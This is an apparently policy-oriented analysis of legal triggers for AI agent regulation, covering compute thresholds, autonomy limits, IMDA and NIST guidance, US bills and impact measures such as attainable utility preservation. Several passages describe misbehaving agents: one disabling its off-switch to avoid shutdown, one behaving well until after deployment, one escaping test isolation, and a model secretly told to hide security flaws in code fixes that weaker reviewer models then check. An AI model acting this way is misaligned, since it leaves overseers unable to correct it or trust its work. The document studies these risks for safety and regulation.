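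Updating a compute threshold doesn't help when two models use the same compute but have different abilities, or when a customer adds tools later. It also doesn't undo the release of a model that anyone has been able to download for a year. Compute thresholds are therefore much better for finding the developers likely to reach a new ability first than for controlling that ability once it is cheap to reproduce.

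### Systems B and C

The duties would clearly apply to System B, the chat-only frontier model, even though it cannot open a file or send a payment. If its training run cost $200 million at Heim and Koessler's price, it took almost 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above every threshold in the table. Its developer probably also earns more than $500 million a year from it. Supporters of compute thresholds would defend this result because someone could steal the model or the developer could give it tools next month, and by then it would be late to start testing.

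System C, the invoice agent, falls far below both the EU and American thresholds. If its model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a hundredth of the EU threshold and a thousandth of the American one. The agent's connection to the bank doesn't change this figure. Heim and Koessler could fairly reply that they designed the filter for large-scale harm to society, and that other rules should cover the risk to a small firm's savings.

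The firm might also replace System C's model with System B's, through a paid connection to the developer's servers. The agent would then run on a model whose provider has safety duties, which Gardhouse and colleagues count as one way the AI Act applies to agents. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would also have to be able to suspend the firm's account. But the compute threshold would give the firm itself no new duties, and its agent could still send payments to anyone.

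## The case for autonomy and permissions

The owner of System C, the invoice agent, can write down what it may do, such as paying known suppliers up to €500 each, and how many payments it may make before someone checks them, but not their effects. Supporters of an autonomy or permissions trigger therefore want legal duties to depend on what an agent may do and how long it may continue without a human check. An inspector can read both in the agent's settings before it runs.

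### How Osogami's rule works

Osogami turns this idea into a rule for preventing human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. He finds that impact measures, which are formulas for how much an agent changes its environment, work only in fairly simple settings. Calculating them requires knowing the state of the environment. A program can read the whole state of a small simulated grid, but nobody can do this for the internet or a national economy. A regulator could not simply pick a few features to watch either, because nobody knows everything that could start a catastrophe.

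Actions are easier to observe. Designers usually choose which actions an agent can take, and the agent can record each one. Osogami's rule uses this in five steps:

1. The developer lists the agent's possible actions and removes any that could be catastrophic on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
2. The remaining actions, such as writing a document or searching the web, are acceptable one at a time in normal conditions. A long series of them could still create a dangerous situation, so the regulator assesses whole sequences.
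3. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are very safe, agents may take up to T actions in a row.
4. An agent that has not finished after T actions shuts down or continues under careful human supervision.
5. If sequences of T actions also prove very safe over a period of use, the limit can rise again.

Developers, or the firms that deploy agents, would send the regulator a description of the action space (everything the agent may do without asking), an autonomy limit with an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence that sequences of actions shorter than the limit are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent. Action spaces and limits would vary by type of agent.

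The move from T − 1 to T depends on an assumption about how quickly danger can grow. Let g(z) be the unknown danger of a sequence z, which is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. Osogami assumes that the danger of two sequences never differs by more than the distance d between them. If a known sequence z₀ has a safety margin of ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε, then for any sequence z within distance ε:

g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

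In Osogami's example, the distance is the difference in length and the margin ε is 1, so a good record at 1,000 actions would permit 1,001. He intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but how much it does so depends on the distance and margin, which governments would have to choose. If each extra action required a week of evidence, going from 1,000 actions to 10,000 would take about 173 years. But when Osogami applies the same reasoning to training compute, he measures distance on a logarithmic scale, which allows a tenfold increase in one step. Measuring length that way would let the agent go from 1,000 actions to 10,000 at once.

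The assumption is also very strong when distance measures only the difference in length between two sequences. Any two sequences of 1,000 actions are then at distance zero, so they must be equally dangerous, even if one adds calendar entries and the other changes a power station's settings. Separate limits for each type of agent would reduce this problem. Osogami also mentions finer ways to compare sequences and accepts that such mathematical guarantees may not hold in the real world.

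The safety evidence would be incomplete too. An agent with 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions, so a developer could observe only a tiny fraction of them. Osogami distrusts safety tests partly because an agent might behave well until some date after it is deployed, but such an agent would also build up a good record under his rule.

### One payment and 10,000 file reads

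Suppose System C sends €80,000 to a fraudster in a single payment, while another agent reads 10,000 files and changes none of them. If the law counted every action and required agents to stop after each 1,000, the second agent would have to stop nine times before finishing a harmless job, while System C could make the payment without stopping.

Osogami answers half of this problem. He would let regulators count only actions with tangible effects outside the agent, such as calls to other programs or dealings with people and machines. Steps in the agent's own reasoning would not count. If regulators also left out file reads, the second agent's total would fall to zero.

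The payment would still count as 1, the same as a payment of €5. Osogami assumes that no single action in the list is catastrophic, but he means catastrophic for humanity, and his rule is not meant to protect a small firm's savings. A regulator who wanted to protect them could cap payments in the action space. That would work well, but it would limit an action by the size of its effect, so the regulator would be using influence after all. Still, judging a type of action in advance is much easier than observing the state of the world afterwards.

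Leaving out file reads also has a drawback. If the second agent sent a stranger one email containing what it had learned from 10,000 confidential files, its count would be 1.

### A task split among ten agents

Suppose the limit is 200 counted actions and a task takes 1,000. A single agent would have to stop four times for a human. If a developer split the task among ten agents that took 100 actions each, none would have to stop, although the combined effect could be the same.

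Osogami proposes counting the agents' actions together. He represents them as an action graph, a diagram that connects each action to those that depend on it. A graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N − 1 actions are known to be very safe. A program that coordinates the ten agents could keep a running total and stop them all at 200. Agents without a coordinator would have to report their actions to one another.

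This would cover System D, whose agents pass results to each other on a developer's computers, as long as the developer recorded all their exchanges. It would not cover agents that cooperate by chance. For example, ten firms' agents might read the same news story and each cancel an order with the same supplier, which then goes bankrupt. Each agent takes one action and sends nothing to the others, so there is no shared graph to count. Osogami admits he has no solution for such cases. An influence trigger that assessed one agent at a time would miss them too.

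Enforcement is another open question. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, but he acknowledges that malicious users could get around this and would have to face legal penalties instead. A counter in the software around the agent would be safer because the agent would have less opportunity to change it.

### Scales of autonomy

Other researchers grade autonomy by what the human does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role:

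- **Operator.** The user directs every action.
- **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan and act together, and the user can take over at any point.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads, but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk situation or needs permission.
- **Observer.** The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

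System C is at the observer level because it pays invoices without asking anyone. Devin, a commercial agent that writes software, is at the approver level.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to help companies sort the agents they build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. It cites driving automation as evidence that such a scale can support regulation. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes the six levels of the driving scale. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 4, it drives without relying on anyone to take over, but only in specified conditions, and at level 5 it can do so in any conditions.

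The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks because AI agents differ greatly in what they can do, while all cars can do roughly the same things, so the driver's role accounts for much of the difference between driving systems. An agent that sorts its owner's holiday photos without supervision is at the observer level, while one that runs a chemical plant and asks before major changes is at the lower approver level. The driving scale also depends partly on where the car may drive, but the five user roles don't depend on where an agent operates or what it can reach. A regulator who used the roles alone would supervise the photo agent more strictly than the agent running the chemical plant.

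Human approval may also mean very little. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem at the approver level. A scale based on roles would record System A's loan officer as in control, even though she almost always follows the score. Osogami's limit has the same weakness if the human who should check an agent after 200 actions simply clicks "continue".

Even the names of the levels can mislead, because scales use them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, reproduces an older scale that calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. The scale by Feng and colleagues instead applies these names to the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A law that imposed duties at "level 3" would have to specify which scale it used.

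Autonomy has the practical advantage that an inspector may be able to assess it without running the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) describes a pilot study that rated several applications from their code. Examining the code would show when the program is designed to consult a human, but not how carefully the human responds.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats permissions and autonomy as separate questions. In January 2026 it launched guidance for organisations that use agents, which it revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The guidance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

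IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" over several steps towards a user's goal. This definition does not mention effects on an environment, but the executive summary treats agents' ability to "make changes to their environment" as a source of new risk.

IMDA then separates an agent's action space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much humans are involved. The action space mostly affects how severe a mistake would be, and autonomy mostly affects how likely one is. For example, if System C sent one payment in 1,000 to the wrong person and each mistake cost €80,000, the expected loss would be €80 per payment. Requiring a human to approve payments might reduce the number of mistakes, while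 capping payments at €500 would reduce the expected loss to 50 cents per payment even if the agent made just as many. A regulator would need to look at both, because the cap wouldn't show up in a measurement of autonomy, nor the approval rule in a measurement of the action space.

IMDA's list of risk factors also includes the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Assessing these factors is close to assessing the agent's attainable influence.

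One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might combine them. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its employees' requests for technical help. Before switching it on, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos therefore had to estimate the agent's possible effects before deciding how much autonomy to allow. The case study comes from the company and gives no error rates, so it shows that the method is workable but not that it is safe.

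IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to limits written in an agent's instructions, which the agent may ignore or forget. But some tools are too broad for such limits to help much. IMDA points out that a "computer use agent", which operates a browser by clicking and typing, can do anything a person could do with that computer. A reader might learn almost nothing about what it could change from a short list of its permitted actions. System D has a similar problem, because permission to run commands on a test computer could let it attack the isolation around that computer.

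Osogami would say that an agent is not ready for use if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to establish that each action is safe. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out many general-purpose agents that companies already sell. Supporters of his approach might accept losing these agents to prevent a global catastrophe, but the standard would be hard to justify for an agent that fills in expense forms.

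### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described agents in two different ways. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) explicitly mentions effects on an environment, describing agents as capable of "planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments".

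NIST also used effects to limit the scope of its request, asking only about agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and mostly excluding chatbots. System C would be in scope because a payment persists, and System B would not, although a false belief can persist too. Developers can apply this test before an agent runs, because they usually know whether it can send a message or alter a database. But the test does not rank the agents that can make lasting changes.

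In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). A concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), concerns how organisations should identify agents and control their access. It defines agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision" in pursuit of complex goals. The definition leaves out effects on an environment, probably because the project is about access.

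Two of the questions that Booth and colleagues put to the public point to difficulties in basing regulation on permissions. Computer security experts recommend "least privilege", or giving a program only the access it needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to do this for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". If nobody knows what an agent will need, its owner has to choose between permissions so narrow that it keeps stopping and permissions so broad that they barely limit it. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines from several sources. A summary of 10,000 files might be sensitive even if each file is harmless alone.

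Respondents to the January request broadly agreed that the basic principles of computer security still apply to agents but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). None of these documents imposes legal duties.

### The AI AGENT Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would make authorisation a legal trigger. The bill is mainly meant to let consumers use agents of their choice on large online platforms. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) describes an agent as something that can perceive its environment, make decisions and take actions, but the draft law uses a much narrower term.

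The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would apply to a "custodial user agent", meaning software "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform for that user in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The definition of a custodial user agent doesn't mention AI or effects on an environment, so a simple program that follows fixed rules could qualify if a user has properly authorised it.

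The provider of such an agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agent would have to act with reasonable care, follow the user's directions, keep real-time records of its actions, and not pass its authority to another company's agent without specific permission. Users could not waive these protections. In return, platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms, though never more access than the user has.

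This is a sensible way to regulate an agent that acts for someone, much as the law regulates human agents. It is less suited to protecting everyone else, because the draft prohibits foreseeable harm to the user but has no equivalent rule for harm to a supplier or another customer. The draft would cover System C only when the system dealt with a large enough platform, such as a very large online bank. An agent's actual influence would help determine the fine, because the Commission would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation, but it would not determine whether the duties applied.

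The definition would not cover an agent that nobody has authorised. A platform could refuse it access, but the draft's duties of care would not apply to the agent.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed partly at such agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced it in September 2026 after agents had taken unauthorised actions in several tests, which Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as the reason for the bill. NIST would have a year to write standards for finding and controlling agents on an organisation's network. According to Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), organisations would learn how to:

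- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems
- verify who built and operates each one
- detect agents "behaving outside their approved limits"
- withdraw an agent's access at any time

The standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while other organisations would receive guidance.

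| Text | How it describes the agents it covers | Does that description mention effects on an environment? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, IMDA | "independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" | No, but the risk factors do | Voluntary guidance |
| NIST, January 2026 | "autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments" | Yes | Request for information |
| NIST, February 2026 | "taking action with limited human supervision" | No | Draft concept paper |
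| AI AGENT Act | "expressly authorized by a user" | No | Discussion draft |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, in Gottheimer's summary | "every AI agent operating on their systems" | No | Federal bill |

An inventory doesn't distinguish an agent that can read one calendar from one that can empty a bank account, so it would be a poor basis for deciding how strict other duties should be. But it would help with a problem shared by every trigger based on permissions. An employee at System C's firm might install a second agent without telling the owner, and she can't limit or log an agent she doesn't know about. A working inventory would find that agent before it made a payment. It would give less warning about System D, because the developer already knows that those agents exist and what it has permitted them to do.

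## Whether an agent's impact can be given a number

The efficacy scale ranks agents' influence only roughly, by judgment. Researchers who train AI agents have tried to be more exact by using impact measures, which are formulas designed to make agents more careful. A regulator setting a numerical limit on influence would also need something similar.

### Penalising an agent for changing the world

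Agents cause side effects partly because designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. An agent rewarded for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase unless its designers specified that it should. An impact measure is meant to replace that list with a general penalty for changing things.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, set out an early framework of this kind. They worry that a very powerful AI told to filter spam might do so by shutting down the internet. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty from its score:

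U = u − μR

Here U is what the AI tries to maximise, u measures its success at the task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. R depends on a comparison between the world where someone switches the AI on and the world where nobody ever does.

An agent's impact is hard to put a number on because every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that serves apricots instead of biscuits to an unpredictable voter, who then changes his vote and swings a very close election. They don't want this to count as high impact, because any small event could have had the same result.

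One of their solutions is to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI receives a penalty if switching it on makes any combination of these facts much more or less likely. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them, but nobody could predict how the apricots would affect them. The AI estimates its own effect on the facts, so no one has to measure them. This is convenient for a designer, but a regulator would be relying on the AI's predictions.

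### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a formula that a program can calculate in a small simulation. They separate two choices a designer has to make: which course of events to use as the baseline for judging the agent's effects, and how to measure the distance between that baseline and what actually happened.

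Their measure uses the idea that an agent has done damage if it can no longer get to situations it could have reached before. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and "max" means that the agent takes the best route. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count as less reachable. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away scores 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. Relative reachability is then

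d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum covers every state s in the set S of possible states, and |S| is the number of those states. "Baseline" means the baseline state, and "current" means the state the agent is in now. So d is the average loss of reachability, with any gain counted as zero.

In one test, the shortest path to a goal requires the agent to push a box into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right. Suppose this world has 100 states and γ is 1, so that only permanent losses count. If pushing the box into the corner puts 40 states out of reach and pushing it to the right puts 10 out of reach, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1.

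An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It gave both pushes the maximum penalty because the agent cannot exactly undo either, and it would have given the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. When Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on the box test, those with the older penalty pushed the box into the corner, while those with relative reachability took the longer path.

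### Three baselines

The choice of baseline can affect an agent's behaviour as much as the formula does.

| Baseline | What the current state is compared with | Effect on the agent's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began its task | The agent may stop changes that other people or nature would cause |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The agent may finish its task and then undo the benefit |
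| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Avoids both problems, but the agent may ignore harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems with conveyor belts. In the sushi test, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eaten sushi can't be restored. The inaction baseline removed this incentive, since the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

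In the vase test, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. With most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline prevented this by penalizing the rescue only once.

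Stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent did nothing more. Researchers therefore simulate what would follow from the action and from inaction, and compare the two futures.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found that this can still leave an agent with no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. They recommend comparing outcomes with those of a default course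 of action that runs from the beginning of the task, but leave open how to choose that default.

A regulator would face the same choice of baseline with System C, the invoice agent. A starting-state baseline would compare the firm's accounts on Friday with those on Monday, so it would also count changes the agent didn't make, such as customers paying their own bills. An inaction baseline would require a guess about what would have happened without the agent. Every payment the agent made would count as a change if nobody else would have paid the invoices, but almost none would if the owner would have paid them by hand.

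### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced both the stepwise baseline and a measure based on goals instead of states. They call their method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Its penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

The sum covers auxiliary goals, numbered by i, which the designer supplies only for measurement. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i if it first took action a, and Q_i(s, do nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal if it first did nothing. The vertical bars make a loss and a gain of the same size count equally. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ is a weight that serves the same purpose as Armstrong and Levinstein's μ.

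The method assumes that designers will sometimes describe a task wrongly. They may not know which goal they should have given the agent, but an action that ruins its ability to pursue many different goals has probably ruined its ability to pursue the right one too. For example, breaking a factory machine interferes with making every product the machine could make.

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can either archive or delete some old files. The designer chooses three auxiliary goals, and the table shows the agent's ability to achieve each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

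| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an old file | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Print a report | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Have free space | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The penalties are:

Archive: |0.7 − 0.8| + |0.9 − 0.9| + |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.1 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.5

Delete: |0 − 0.8| + |0.9 − 0.9| + |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.8 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.2

A law that imposed duties above 0.6 would cover deletion but not archiving, which seems right. If the designer drops the first goal, however, both actions score 0.4 and neither is covered, although deletion still destroys the files. The formula separated the two actions only because whoever chose the goals had already judged that being able to restore files matters.

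Someone must also decide whose abilities count. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a 2026 paper on training AI to care for others, notes that AUP protects "the agent's own options". If the agent archives the files on a drive that only it can open, its penalty stays at 0.5 because it can still restore them, but their owner can no longer open them.

### Why gains count as well as losses

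The extra free space, which the user asked for, adds 0.4 to each penalty. If only losses counted, archiving would score 0.1 and deletion 0.8, and the difference would be much clearer.

Turner and colleagues count gains in ability as well as losses because an agent might act to avoid correction. If its designers are about to shut it down and it disables its off-switch, it becomes better able to achieve almost every goal than if it had done nothing. A measure that counted only losses would give this a penalty of zero, while AUP gives it a large one. A regulator concerned about influence would probably want to count gains too, since an agent that acquires new passwords may not have harmed anyone yet.

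Penalising every difference has the disadvantage of penalising improvements too. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can hold back desirable changes more than penalising losses does. Researchers still differ on which to penalise. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, adopts the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects.

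### Results in grid worlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tried AUP in five grid worlds, small simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. Each contained one side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on its belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The full version of AUP passed all five tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues also tested AUP with one part changed at a time. It failed the off-switch and pallet tests with a starting-state baseline, the vase test with an inaction baseline, and the off-switch test when it counted only losses. Whether an agent passed therefore depended on details that a statute would have to specify.

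The auxiliary goals in the crate test were generated at random, and about five were enough. Goals may still need to be chosen carefully in other environments. A grid world with one crate contains little else, so most random goals will depend on where the crate is. On an office computer, a random goal might concern the colour of an icon. Choosing at random also involves a value judgment, because it gives more weight to whatever the description of the environment covers in most detail.

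*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test. It uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a board lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby earn it nothing. A program scores side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. The score is roughly how far cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other.

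Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They tested the agents on 100 boards of each type, ten times each. On still boards where the agent had to build patterns, a moderate penalty reduced side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 of the maximum but also lowered the task score from 0.48 to 0.42. Doubling the penalty reduced side effects to 0.13 and the task score to 0.27.

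The penalty worked badly on boards with "spawners", which keep creating new cells at random. Agents tended to destroy the spawners to keep the board as it had been, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale. When the task was to remove patterns, even a small penalty increased the disruption to the random areas from 0.09 to 0.91.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested AUP in SafeLife, using a single auxiliary goal that a program generated from 100,000 steps of random exploration. On three pattern-building tasks, AUP agents caused 28, 63 and 39 per cent as many side effects as agents trained by the same method without a penalty. On the third task, which included spawners, the AUP agent also earned 11 per cent more reward. On a pattern-removal task, AUP prevented only about a quarter of the side effects.

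These were good results for the time, since nobody had told the agents to protect green cells. They also showed that the researchers understood little about how to choose auxiliary goals. To their surprise, four or eight goals worked less well than one, although more goals had helped in the grid worlds. When they raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### A penalty adjusted to a target rate of violations

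The agents in those experiments learned by trial and reward in simulations. Businesses now mostly use agents based on language models, and nobody can calculate Q_i for an agent that works on the open internet. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to such agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with reviewers, which can be smaller language models. Each reviewer scores every action the agent is considering and a cautious default action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's, again with gains and losses counted alike. The agent then takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

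They also offer a way to set λ, by updating it after each action:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

In the simplest case, ℓ is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. The target rate of violations is α, and η controls the size of each adjustment. If α and η are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09, which makes the agent more cautious, and a safe action lowers it by 0.01. Nine safe actions cancel out one violation, so λ stays level only if about one action in ten is a violation.

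Overman and Bayati prove that the average rate of violations can exceed the target by at most

((λ_max − λ_0)/η + 1)/n

after n actions, where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ_max is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If λ_max is 0.8, λ_0 is 0 and η is 0.1, the possible excess is 9 percentage points after 100 actions but less than a tenth of a point after 10,000. The proof assumes that the default is always safe, that the reviewers' scores distinguish every other action from it, and that someone observes whether each action was a violation.

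In one experiment, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three possible fixes for each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The least thorough fix was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix, each seeing only four randomly chosen files from the project.

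| Setting | Chosen fixes with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets but made the agent much less useful. With a 5 per cent target, the agent solved half as many problems as it did without a penalty, and only slightly more than it would have by always choosing the default.

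The other main experiment used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people. In one game, targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent produced violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without a penalty. Caution reduced the agent's performance less than in the first experiment. At the 15 per cent target, the agent earned about as much in the game as without a penalty.

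A regulator could borrow this approach without agreeing on any measure of impact. The law would name a violation, such as paying the wrong person, and set a maximum rate for it. Each developer would then adjust its own penalty to stay below that rate. The law would limit the rate rather than the penalty because a 2 per cent rate means the same thing for two different invoice agents, while a penalty of 0.6 may not. But the rule would depend on what agents actually do, so the regulator could not use it to decide which agents need a safety check before release.

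A rate is also a poor guide when even one violation is unacceptable. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A single escape by an agent being tested in System D could do the damage before λ had risen at all.

### What remains hard

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews the obstacles to using impact measures, several of which remain in the 2026 work. One is that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent that stops steering a car on a motorway will probably cause a crash, so almost any driving looks acceptable compared with inaction. Overman and Bayati allow a default other than inaction, but someone still has to find a safe one.

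Offsetting also remains a problem because it is sometimes desirable. People want the shopping agent to close the door, but they don't want the other agent to put the vase back on the belt. According to Lindner and colleagues, existing baselines either remove the incentive for both actions or allow both. They suggest using a diagram of causes and effects to identify what follows from completing the task, and discouraging the agent only from reversing those consequences. This could work for tasks with a clear end point, but many tasks, such as running a company's accounts, don't have one.

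In chaotic environments, ordinary actions can have large effects. If walking across a field changes next month's weather, an agent that could predict this would be penalized heavily for walking. Better prediction makes the problem worse, although an agent also needs good predictions to avoid real harm. Lindner and colleagues think that comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, would help more than comparing two particular courses of events, but they knew of no working version of this approach.

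The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for every kilogram of waste. If one process releases 10 kilograms of poison and another releases 50 kilograms of oxygen, the AI will choose the poison. Adjusting the weight of the penalty won't fix this, because the plant closes if the weight is high and the AI still chooses the poison if it is low. Similarly, when System C pays €80,000, the firm loses the same amount whether the money goes to a supplier or a fraudster. An impact measure will distinguish the two payments only if the goals it uses include something like receiving the goods.

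Setting the weight is itself risky. A designer might start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be tiny, so that a million small reductions have no effect and the next one makes the AI dangerous. Overman and Bayati's automatic adjustment doesn't remove this risk, since it raises λ only after a violation. There is also Osogami's objection that nobody can observe the full state of the internet or an economy.

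### What a legal threshold would need

A training penalty only has to rank the actions available to one agent in one situation, and its designer can adjust the penalty's weight until the agent behaves well. A legal threshold, however, has to work for systems that different companies have built for different purposes.

If the designer of the disk-space agent measured ability on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the penalties would double to 1.0 for archiving and 2.4 for deletion. Halving λ would keep the agent's behaviour unchanged, but archiving would now exceed a legal limit of 0.6, as deletion already did.

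Turner and colleagues partly solve this by dividing the penalty by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. In the original example this total is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.9, so archiving scores 0.26 and deletion 0.63, whichever scale the designer uses. But a developer could then add ten goals that neither action affects, such as opening a calendar, each with a value of 0.9. The total would rise to 10.9 and the score for deletion would fall to 0.11, well below the limit, without any change in what the agent does.

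The law would therefore have to specify the list of goals. A list for office agents might include restoring any file, recovering any payment and withdrawing any permission. That list would be of little use for assessing System A, which mainly affects who gets a loan, or System D, whose developer mostly wants to know what its agents could do to other people's computers. If each kind of system had its own list, a score of 0.6 for one would not be comparable with 0.6 for another, and the regulator would have to set each limit by judgment.

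Legislators would also have to agree on a baseline. For System A, they could compare the bank's decisions with those of a loan officer working alone, the scoring program the bank used before, or a bank that made no loans. Each comparison would give a different number, and a bank would argue for the one that made its system look least influential.

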